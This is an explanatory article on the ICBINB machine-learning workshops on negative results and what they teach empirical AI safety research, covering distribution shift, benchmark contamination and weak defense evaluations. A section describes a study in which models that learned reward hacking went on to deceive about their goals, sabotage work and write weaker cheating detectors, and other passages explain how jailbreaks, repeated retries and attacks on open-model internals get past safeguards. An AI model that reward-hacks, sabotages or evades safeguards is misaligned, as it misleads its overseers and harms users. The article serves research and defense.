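# The ICBINB workshops on negative results and their relevance to empirical AI safety research

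## What the ICBINB workshops are and where they deal with AI safety

I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) is a volunteer initiative that has run a series of machine-learning workshops on surprising failures and negative results since December 2020. Each workshop is a day of talks, posters and discussion alongside a large machine-learning conference, either NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The organizers think machine learning's publishing habits hide useful knowledge. Journals and conferences favor methods that work on standard tests. When ICBINB announced its 2025 workshop, it argued that this leaves researchers no place to collect failures from real use. Specialists in one field seldom hear about failures in another, even where the cause may be the same.

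Empirical AI safety research uses experiments and measurements on real models to test whether they behave safely and whether safeguards work. For example, a researcher might send a chatbot several hundred requests for help with a crime, in many different wordings, and count how often it complies. People who do this work and people who attend ICBINB often want to know why a system that did well in the laboratory goes wrong outside it. Any further overlap is less obvious, since most ICBINB papers concern ordinary performance and do not mention harm.

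### Terms

A negative result is a finding that a method or model did not do what theory, earlier work or its authors led people to expect. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)*, the 2023 workshop programme by Buchanan, Feng and colleagues, lists a typical one by Lukas Balles, Cedric Archambeau and Giovanni Zappella, who tried to speed up training by learning from only a well-chosen part of each batch of data. Neither their selection rule nor an older one consistently beat picking examples at random, a comparison that earlier work had left out.

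A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong under stated conditions. For example, language models invent references. In another paper at the 2023 workshop, Ayush Agrawal and colleagues asked models in separate sessions who had written a given article. The models often gave different authors each time for invented articles but answered consistently for real ones. Because of this regularity, researchers can study the error and partly detect it.

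Many of these systems are foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Examples are Segment Anything, which outlines objects in images, and the model behind ChatGPT.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognize a water bird by the water behind it will do well on similar photographs but badly on photographs of the same species on land. Robustness is the more general notion of how well a model's behavior holds up when its inputs change, whether by accident or because an adversary changed them. In the standard example of poor robustness, an attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels of a panda picture, and a classifier labels it a gibbon even though any person would still call it a panda.

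### The editions since 2020

The name, a play on that of a butter substitute, refers to an experience most researchers have had. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, their account of the 2020 workshop, Forde, Ruiz and colleagues describe an elegant idea that all the literature supports but that fails when implemented, even after a search for bugs and a fresh derivation. They limited the first edition to probabilistic machine learning, which represents uncertainty with probabilities. They did so partly because work in this branch separates a model's assumptions from the inference and from the checking of the model, which makes the faulty step easier to find.

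The 2021 edition opened the series to the whole field and focused on "beautiful" ideas that should have worked. ICBINB's *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop* (2021) gives neural networks as an encouraging precedent, since they too failed to beat simpler methods at first. The organizers also invited criticism of evaluation metrics, which has remained a theme of the series.

The tone became stricter in 2022, when Blaas, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, asked authors to state a hypothesis about deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and then refute it by experiment. They quoted the philosopher Karl Popper on how easy it is to find confirmations for a theory if one looks for them. Several talks that year were about defending models against attack. Kathrin Grosse discussed the hope that a classifier's own measure of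 uncertainty would flag the panda altered to be classified as a gibbon, and explained that an attacker who adapts the method can fool that measure too. Piersilvio De Bartolomeis examined certified defenses, which are training methods that come with a proof of resistance to certain small changes in the input. Models with these defenses were less accurate, less robust and less fair than models with ordinary defenses. Neither abstract mentions AI safety, but both speakers were asking whether a safeguard works.

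The December 2023 workshop, held a year after ChatGPT's release, was about foundation models. I Can't Believe It's Not Better's *Call for Papers* (2023) contrasted the series' "slow science" with "leaderboard-ism", the habit of judging research by its rank on a benchmark. The workshop then moved to ICLR. The April 2025 edition in Singapore covered applied deep learning in fields such as healthcare, robotics and education, and also received papers written by an AI system. The edition on 27 April 2026 covered large language models (LLMs) and where they need to improve. The next edition, scheduled for 11 December 2026 at NeurIPS, will cover failure modes of AI in biology (Koo, Brbic and colleagues, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)*, 2026). None of its eight organizers ran the April 2026 workshop.

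Over these six years, the workshops' typical object of study has changed from ideas that didn't work as well as hoped to products that may fail their users. An inference algorithm that loses to its baseline harms nobody, but a language model that fails in a clinic might. Safety began to be mentioned by name as this change took place.

### Where safety enters by name

The 2023 call listed safety first in its short list of failure modes, ahead of explainability and methodological limits. Buchanan and colleagues' programme included an invited talk by David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher known for work on AI safety, titled "Limitations of Fine-Tuning for Aligning LLMs". Krueger also sat on the closing panel. Aligning a model means getting it to act as its developers and users intend, and fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers rely heavily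 on fine-tuning to make models refuse dangerous requests, so its limits are a central question for safety research.

Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi spoke earlier that afternoon on a related question. They studied lighter methods, which steer a model through its context without changing its weights. They showed that these methods can draw out and combine skills the model already has, but cannot teach it tasks that need new patterns of attention (how the model weighs different parts of its input against each other). Their result concerns ability rather than safety, but it is relevant to anyone who hopes to control a model through its prompt.

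Safety was less prominent in 2025. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, Blaas, DCosta and colleagues listed "safety and reliability" in unpredictable applications as one kind of failure, alongside poor performance and ethical or societal problems.

The call for April 2026 went much further. Alignment was one of its five named topics, alongside reasoning, efficiency, agents and hallucinations. The organizers asked for failures of safety tuning, adversarial robustness and goal preservation, which means whether a model keeps to its intended goals, including after release. They listed reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training objective without doing what the objective was for, as a possible reason for failure. They also justified the workshop by writing that alignment is brittle when goals shift or when users attack with prompts. They cited *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025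 report by the AI company Anthropic on how language models could become an insider threat, and studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. These citations do not show that safety researchers drew on the workshops in turn.

Some ICBINB authors also work on AI safety. Owain Evans was an author of a 2023 workshop paper on the Reversal Curse, a failure of language models to learn a fact in both directions. He also studies misalignment, including how cheating at harmless tasks generalizes to misaligned behavior. The 2026 programme (Blaas, DCosta et al., *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, 2026) lists Mary Phuong, who has worked on tests for dangerous capabilities at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible*, each as the last author of a paper. However, an author's work on safety doesn't mean that their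 workshop paper is about safety, and the programme also covers many other subjects. For example, the spotlight talk *Lost in Translation* (ICLR, 2026) was about why leading models struggle with French.

### What the organizers ask of a paper

The 2026 ICBINB call required four elements in a full paper. The first was a problem in a clearly specified setting, with the assumptions and target metrics stated. The second was a solution from earlier literature, including how it works and the conditions under which it should work. The third was the observed outcome, including what failed to improve and by how much, with error bars, the computing budget and details of the data. The fourth was a reason for the failure, with diagnostic experiments and a statement of the conditions under which the finding holds. The workshop also asked for four elements in 2025.

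A 2023 workshop paper by Joy Hsu and colleagues shows the pattern, although the solution was their own. The problem was reasoning about complex questions in text. People often sketch a diagram for such questions, so the researchers had a language model write drawing commands and a vision model read the resulting picture. This method beat a language model that had no extra training but, to their surprise, lost to a single fine-tuned one. After further experiments, they attributed the loss to the vision model's poor understanding of abstract diagrams.

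The fourth element is the most valuable for safety work. A report that a safeguard failed on a particular model soon goes out of date, because developers replace the model. If researchers also explain why the safeguard failed, others can check whether the cause remains in the successor. The requirement is loose, though, because the organizers asked for an investigation and only "ideally" for an answer, capped the main text at four pages, and excused two-page "tiny papers" from supplying all four elements.

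Reviewers nominate papers for two prizes, which both date back to at least 2023. The Entropic Award goes to the most surprising negative result, and the Didactic Award goes to the paper that teaches its readers best. Neither is based on how much harm a failure could cause, which a safety researcher would usually want to know first. A failure that everyone expected and nobody has fixed is a poor candidate for the Entropic Award, even though it may be the one that harms people.

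### How much of the published work bears on safety

The proceedings are a better guide to the workshops' content than the calls for papers, which record what organizers hoped to receive. The 2023 and 2025 volumes of *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"*, published in the series Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), contain 10 and 14 papers respectively. A paper counts here as bearing on safety if its abstract reports a test of one of three things: output that the authors treat as harmful, an attack or a defense, or behavior that the authors themselves connect with safe use. Seven of the 24 papers meet this criterion, four from 2023 and three from 2025.

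Four of the papers are from 2023. Leo Schwinn and colleagues wrote about attacks against language models and defenses that look stronger than they are. Jie Ren and colleagues had models judge their own answers so that doubtful ones could be withheld. This worked, so their result was positive, although the workshop is for negative results. Tomo Lazovich found that ChatGPT described politicians and news outlets more favorably to users who had stated matching political views. Adhithya Saravanan and colleagues found social bias when the image generator Stable Diffusion was used to edit and classify images.

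The clearest case from 2025 is *Know Thy Judge*, a study of the models that label other models' outputs as harmful or safe. Han Wu, Sareh Rowlands and Johan Wahlstrom attacked commercial image classifiers over the internet and had less success than the research literature would suggest, which is a reassuring negative result. Their paper is easy to miss because PMLR lists it under the title of Lazovich's paper from two years earlier. Kenneth Ong's paper has the weakest connection to AI safety of the seven. Ong cites safety as the motive, but the experiment tests how the wording of a task affects language models' play in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game of repeated cooperation or betrayal.

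The numbers depend considerably on which papers count as AI safety research. Without the papers on political slant and social bias, which some would classify as fairness research, the 2023 figure falls to two of 10. Counting every paper on distribution shift or misleading evaluation raises the 2025 figure from three to at least eight of 14. One of the added papers would be a study in which models classified brain-connection maps just as accurately after the researchers had deleted every connection. That paper is not about AI safety, but a safety researcher could use the same check to find out whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

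The proceedings also leave out many accepted papers. In 2023 only selected papers were eligible, and their authors could decline. The I Can't Believe It's Not Better Initiative also let authors opt out in 2025, and papers left out of the volume could still go to other venues. The 2023 programme had 36 papers, but the volume holds only 10 of them and none of the three chosen for contributed talks. Judged by their abstracts, six of the 36 papers meet the same criterion: the four above, Agrawal's study of invented references, and one by Canyu Chen and Kai Shu, who found that misinformation from language models can be harder to detect than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. Six of 36 is a much smaller share than four of 10, so the volume makes the 2023 workshop look more concerned with safety than it was. The Reversal Curse paper, which is also missing from the volume, does not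 meet the criterion because its abstract describes a failure of generalization and mentions no harm.

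## How models fail outside the conditions they were trained on

Training adjusts a model until its average error on one collection of data is low. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the right answer, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Two averages then matter:

Error in training: E_train[L(f(x), y)]

Error in use: E_use[L(f(x), y)]

The two expressions differ only in how often each kind of input occurs. Training lowers the first, but a low first value implies a low second value only if the two sets of inputs are alike or the model happens to have learned a rule that works for both. Suppose that, for the water-bird classifier, bird and background match in 95% of the training photographs. A rule that uses only the background is then wrong 5% of the time. If they match in only 30% of users' photographs, the same rule is wrong on 70% of them, and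 this cannot be predicted from the training error.

Researchers have designed many training methods to close this gap, which are known as domain generalization methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test with seven datasets, each of which combines several kinds of data. Ordinary training, which simply minimizes average error, matched or beat the special methods on all seven when it was implemented carefully.

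### The Reversal Curse

A language model can fail even when the only difference between training and use is the order of the words in a sentence. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A" from it. Buchanan and colleagues selected the paper as one of the three contributed talks at the 2023 ICBINB workshop.

The main experiment used facts about invented people, so they could not have been in the model's earlier training data. One fact was that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. They added 30 more facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed, then tested it in both directions. For facts trained with the description first,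 the model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in the other.

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the list, so the failure was not due to knowledge that was slightly too weak to show up in its answers. Larger models, other training settings, a dataset more than ten times the size and a second model family all gave the same result.

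Another experiment in the paper is closer to safety work because it involved instructions. The researchers trained Llama models on rules about how to answer particular questions. The models followed the rules on more than 80% of held-out questions when the question came before the answer, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first ("answer with this when you see that"), a rate probably no better than chance.

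To test real facts, the team asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. The team then reversed the question, using only the pairs GPT-4 had supplied. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one success in ten tries counted as correct. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not name her son when given her name.

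The celebrity result is weaker evidence than the invented facts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed a similar gap. The invented facts have a different weakness, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning on short synthetic sentences, which is not how a model acquires most of its knowledge. A model can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores rather than in the model's ability to reason.

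The two averages suggest why. Language models of this kind learn to predict each word from the words before it. For the sentence "A is B", the training loss includes the probability of B given A, but not the probability of A given B. Later work fits this account. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on reversed text, with names left intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a subtler remedy, adding near-tautologies to the training data, such as the statement that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from zero to nearly 50%. However, a remedy of this sort may not teach the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026),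 in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internals of models trained to fill in hidden words, which do better at reversal, and found signs that they store the two directions as separate entries.

How much of the problem remains in recent models depends on the test. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) repeated the invented-celebrity experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question. The researchers then trained the model to reason at length before answering, and it got some questions right indirectly. When asked who the record-breaking free-diver was, it went through the names it could recall, retrieving each description until one fitted. Its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, well below its accuracy when the facts were in its prompt.

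The gap is now much smaller on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning cut the difference from nine points to two. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the researchers conclude that models store the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it. That is probably true of the facts they tested, but many facts on Wikipedia appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in its training data, and the Gemini experiment suggests that it mostly can't.

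A developer who trains a model not to reveal which chemicals make a certain poison should test it by asking for the chemicals and also by asking what those chemicals make, because the first question checks only the trained direction. Berglund and colleagues did not study refusals, so whether refusals depend on direction in the same way is an open question.

### How much robustness comes from familiar data

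Models trained on billions of web pages or images often do well on tests that earlier models failed. One explanation is that large and varied data teach more general rules. Another is that the web already contains the kinds of data that were meant to be new to the models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these two explanations. The paper later appeared in the 2025 ICBINB proceedings.

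The study examined CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP does well on sketches, paintings and clip art, while older image classifiers, which learned mostly from photographs, did badly on them. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that CLIP still did well after images closely resembling the test images were removed from its training data, which seemed to rule out contamination. But removing near-copies of particular sketches leaves other sketches in place. The new study found that at least 6.4% of the supposedly cleaned data, around 11 million images, still consisted of "renditions" such as these.

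To remove the whole style, the team labeled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set the thresholds so that a positive decision was right 98% of the time on validation data. Applied to about 200 million web images, the classifiers yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The team also cleaned the test sets, several of which turned out to mix the two styles. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on different collections of 57 million images and measured how often its first answer was right:

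| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

A CLIP model trained without renditions had 17.8% accuracy on them, compared with 39.6% for one trained with them, but was no less accurate on natural images. The proportion of accuracy lost on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, which gives some reason to expect a similar loss with larger sets.

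A score of 17.8% is far above guessing, so CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs. The true figure for an unseen style may be lower, because with a filter precision of 98%, about one in fifty images in the "natural" set, or around a million, would not be clearly natural. The study also covers only one kind of model and one pair of styles. The researchers expect the same result elsewhere because earlier work found that training data matter more for robustness than model design, but they did not test this.

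The same doubt applies to safety tests. A chatbot that refuses a new family of jailbreaks may have learned a general rule about harmful requests, or it may have been trained on many similar attacks. Only someone who can search the training data, or train a model without those attacks, can tell which. This is a harder problem than ordinary test-set contamination, where the test questions themselves have leaked into the training data.

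### Why unfamiliar data can look normal

If nobody can guarantee that a system will behave well on unfamiliar inputs, the system might at least detect them and pass them to a person. One natural method uses a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are. Inputs with low probability would count as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different source or kind of data than the training set.

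In practice this can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they learned from. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, a paper from the 2021 ICBINB workshop, gave a short explanation. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to an input, and let q be the true distribution of the data that someone feeds to it. The average score is E_q[log p]. Adding and subtracting log q gives

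E_q[log p] = E_q[log q] − E_q[log q − log p]

The first term on the right is −H(q), where H is the entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the data are. The expression after the minus sign is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data and is never negative. So

E_q[log p] = −H(q) − KL(q||p)

A detector needs only the divergence, but the score also depends on the entropy. Suppose familiar data have entropy 10 and the model fits them perfectly, with a divergence of 0. Their average score is −10. Unfamiliar data with entropy 3 and divergence 5 have an average score of −3 − 5 = −8. A higher score counts as more normal, so the unfamiliar data look more normal than the familiar data. Better training cannot help here, because the model already fits the familiar data perfectly. The unfamiliar data score higher because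 they are simpler, as house numbers are simpler than photographs. The effect runs in one direction only, so a model trained on house numbers does not rate photographs as more normal than house numbers.

These are averages, but a detector has to judge single inputs. After the workshop, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem added a bound on how often a randomly drawn unfamiliar input outscores a randomly drawn familiar one. The probability is at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the gap between the average scores and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two scores. In the example, μ is 2, so if σ² is 0.4, the detector ranks at least 90% of such pairs incorrectly.

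A partial remedy is to subtract the score that a second, more general model r assigns to the same data. The entropy then cancels and leaves KL(q||r) − KL(q||p). Continuing the example, suppose that r has a divergence of 4 from the familiar data and 1 from the unfamiliar data. The familiar data now score 4 − 0 = 4 and the unfamiliar data score 1 − 5 = −4, so the familiar data correctly score higher. But the remedy depends on the choice of r, and if r fit the unfamiliar data badly enough, the order would reverse again.

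Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem proposed no new detector and ran no experiments to measure how much of the failure comes from entropy. They accept that imperfect models are probably part of the cause. If a model fitted the photographs perfectly and no house number could occur among them, the divergence would be infinite and the detector would work. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) later examined whether raising the entropy of the unfamiliar data makes it easier to separate from the familiar data.

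A monitor that uses a language model to flag improbable prompts could fail for the same reason. It may assign a higher probability to a dangerous request in short, plain, predictable English than to a harmless but eccentric one. High probability is no evidence that an input is safe, though low probability can be a useful signal.

### Models' judgments of their own work

Another possible safeguard is the model's own account of what it is doing. Agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) increasingly have to plan, delegate and decide when to stop, which requires them to estimate how their work is going. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested models' estimates of how long a task takes. The study used 68 tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to summarizing technical documents, and four models, which the paper counts as four families although OpenAI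 made two of them.

Before each task, Garikaparthi asked the model how many seconds it would need, then ran the task and timed it. The paper's headline claim that the estimates were four to seven times too long applies only to the two OpenAI models. The median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The two small open models tended to underestimate, with medians of 0.55 for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B, and their estimates showed no significant relation to the real durations.

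Garikaparthi's explanation is that the models learn from training text how long tasks take people, and apply those durations to themselves. A second test supports this. GPT-5 was given 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that sounded harder was quicker, and it identified the slower task only twice, which is worse than guessing. The sample is small, but the errors are consistent with judging duration by how hard a task sounds. The models also lack information they need, because the real duration depends on the hardware, the network and the server load, none of which appear in the prompt.

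Doing the work first did not make the estimates much more accurate. After finishing tasks that took about 8 seconds, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 42 seconds. In six jobs with tools, it overestimated the two that took about ten seconds, but afterwards estimated roughly half a minute or less for the four that took about ten minutes. Feedback may help more. When Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how wrong one estimate had been, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, although on a different set of tasks. This improvement fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the limitation is architectural.

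Garikaparthi recommends that designers use external clocks, records of how long similar tasks took, explicit time budgets and hard timeouts. This advice holds whichever explanation of the cause is right. The same caution is sensible for other things agents report about themselves, such as whether they ran the tests or stayed within their permissions. The study measured only time, and a model might be much better at judging whether its code works. But an operator can't assume so, and a log or clock that can settle the question is better evidence than the agent's answer. Newer models may also do better than the four tested.

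### When safety training covers only chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be safe and then tested it outside the training conditions, which none of the studies discussed so far did. The paper is not from ICBINB, but it is a direct example of distribution shift in safety training.

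The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described reward hacking, meaning ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on real Anthropic coding tasks that were open to these tricks. At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It gave deceptive answers about its goals, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, its detectors were only 65% as effective as a baseline model's. Runs that penalized the cheating showed no such rise in misalignment.

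The team next applied standard safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but kept up to 70% of its earlier misalignment on agentic tasks. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Adding agentic prompts to the safety training removed the problem. This resembles the CLIP result, where putting renditions back into the training data restored accuracy on renditions. Both remedies added the missing conditions to the training, which is possible only for conditions that someone has thought of. A different remedy, applied at an earlier stage, was to add a line to the coding prompts saying that the cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

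Outside researchers could not check these results directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication on open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They found that the models readily learned to cheat in most settings, but that the wider misalignment was much less consistent. After learning about the tricks from documents, as in Anthropic's main experiment, one 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 65% of runs on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of runs on the three other tests. Two of the four models did not learn to cheat from documents.

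The replication differed from the original in several ways that might explain this. The models were probably smaller, the tasks were competitive programming problems rather than Anthropic's own coding tasks, and the team used a stricter judge because the original judge had counted confused or garbled answers as misaligned. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that open models may associate cheating with bad character less strongly than Claude does. Their results make it doubtful that reward hacking leads to broad misalignment in every model. They did not repeat the comparison between chat-like and agentic safety training, so the replication is not evidence for or against the 70% figure.

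## How evaluations overstate performance and safety

The UK AI Security Institute's switch to a stricter judge suggests that a reported misalignment rate depends on the grader as well as the model. The grader can make any score misleading. Two other common causes are that the model saw the test during training and that the test measures something other than what its name implies. These faults need separate checks, because even a perfect grader can't distinguish a remembered answer from a reasoned one, and a bad grader will still misjudge answers to new questions.

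### Test questions in the training data

The worry with programming tests is simpler than the one in the CLIP study. The model may have been trained on the test questions, perhaps with their solutions. In March 2023 Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the competition site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones.

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, another contributed talk at the 2023 ICBINB workshop, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of observation into a large study. They could not search the training data of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo because OpenAI keeps it secret, but OpenAI had stated that the data mostly ended in September 2021. That date divides similar problems into those the models could have read and those they probably could not. Economists call this a natural experiment because nobody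 arranged the division for the study.

The team collected 8,116 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and 837 mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. They counted how often public code repositories on GitHub mentioned each problem by name or number, as a rough guide to how often it appeared in the training data. For each Codeforces problem, the model wrote one program, and the researchers recorded how many of the site's test cases the program passed. For Project Euler, the model simply gave the answer. They then fitted a regression of this form:

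pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × released after the cutoff

The multiplication means that the regression estimates the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence separately for older and newer problems. If memory helps the models, then among equally difficult problems, GitHub presence should raise the pass rate before the cutoff but not after it. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

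| Effect of GitHub presence | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 | 1.000 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 | 1.014 (not significant) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 | No problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (not significant) | No problems solved |

Each figure is the factor by which the odds of success multiply when the logarithm of GitHub presence rises by one. For a problem with a 50% pass rate, a factor of 1.045 raises the rate to 51.1%, and a factor of 1.478 raises it to 59.6%.

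The Codeforces result for GPT-4 is the strongest. A lack of data probably doesn't explain why no effect was detected after the cutoff. Newer problems have had less time to collect mentions on GitHub, which could make a real effect harder to detect, but the 95% confidence interval after the cutoff runs from 0.986 to 1.014, well below 1.045. If GPT-4 did better on popular problems because they are clear, standard exercises, popularity should have kept predicting success after September 2021. Roberts and colleagues accept that some hidden factor might explain the pattern, but it would have to have changed at about the same date.

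The Project Euler result is weaker. Neither model solved any of the newer puzzles, so the regression has nothing to estimate. That is consistent with contamination, but also with the newer puzzles being too hard.

Two direct tests of memory did not support the simplest account either. When the researchers gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, the problem's presence on GitHub made no difference. When they asked for the tags that Codeforces attaches to a problem, the models did worse on problems with more mentions, possibly because people who copy a problem seldom copy its tags. The models also passed fewer tests on harder problems both before and after the cutoff, so memory did not account for all of their success. The study gives good evidence that exposure raised the scores, but it cannot show what they would have been without exposure.

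Keeping test questions out of training data is difficult. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, contains a marker string so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training, but BIG-bench still got into GPT-4's training data. Private tests avoid this problem for a time, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Roberts and colleagues recommend that test makers release questions in stages, so that some are always newer than the model.

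Release dates help less with safety tests, because a newly published question may still resemble the training material. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them.

### Tests that measure something else

A model can score well on unseen questions in a way the test's designers did not intend. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, a spotlight paper at the 2023 workshop, concerns tests of whether models can combine familiar concepts in new ways when they match pictures with text. Suppose a picture shows a person riding a horse, and the model must choose between "a person riding a horse" and "a horse riding a person". The test is meant to require looking at the picture, but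 anyone who knows English can guess the answer without seeing it.

Language models without access to the images beat most of the vision-language models on the benchmarks by using their knowledge of which sentences are likely. The researchers also found that attempts to improve how models combine concepts had relied on this knowledge, called a linguistic prior, and not on information in the image. They proposed a measure called hard test accuracy to show how much the prior contributes to a score, and a new benchmark without this shortcut.

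A tester can check for this with little effort by removing the information that the task is supposed to require and seeing whether the score falls, as in the 2025 study that deleted every connection from its brain maps. A similar check would suit tests of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in a test contains an alarming word and no harmless request does, a filter that looks only for those words will get full marks, and a chatbot with the same score may understand harm no better than the filter does.

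A test can also measure something narrower than its readers assume. Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, but someone handing over a task wants to know whether it will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured both. It ran 18 models repeatedly on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

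The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the lowest scored 80.5%. Weaker models' scores fell far more. Some drop is expected because each additional try is another chance to fail. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and twenty in a row with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

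The researchers kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so these figures describe known weak spots rather than easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a text-only model might be much more reliable. Still, the distinction matters for safeguards because a user can try again. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks twenty times has a 46% chance of getting an answer.

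### Defenses that met only weak attacks

Tests of defenses have a further weakness, because their results depend on the skill of the tester. Let s(a) be the share of harmful requests that get past a defense under attack a. Two quantities are then easy to confuse:

Measured weakness: the highest s(a) among the attacks that someone tried

Real weakness: the highest s(a) among all the attacks available to an adversary

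Testers try only some of the available attacks, so, grading errors aside, the measured attack success rate can't exceed the rate that all available attacks would achieve together, and better testing can only raise it. A low measured rate may therefore mean that the defense is strong or that nobody attacked it seriously.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that language-model research was about to repeat a mistake from earlier work on neural networks. For about a decade, researchers had proposed defenses and tested them badly, and others had to correct their claims. This slowed the field and gave people a false sense of security. To show how easily this could happen again, they examined a recently proposed defense for language models and found that an evaluation without precautions specific to such models overestimated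 its robustness.

Most tests send the model hostile prompts, which misses some of what an attacker can do with an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Someone who has the weights can also interfere with the numbers by which the model represents text internally, and a defense that works against prompts may do nothing against this. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend that the threat model (the statement of what an attacker knows and can do) include such interference when the model is open. They also offer a first set of prerequisites for robustness tests, to reduce the number of faulty evaluations. This threat matters much less for a closed model that users reach only through a company's website, so a defense that is useless for an open model may still be adequate for a closed one.

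Tests can also understate safety, as with the commercial image classifiers that Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom attacked. An attack that works in the laboratory may need access or information that a real attacker lacks.

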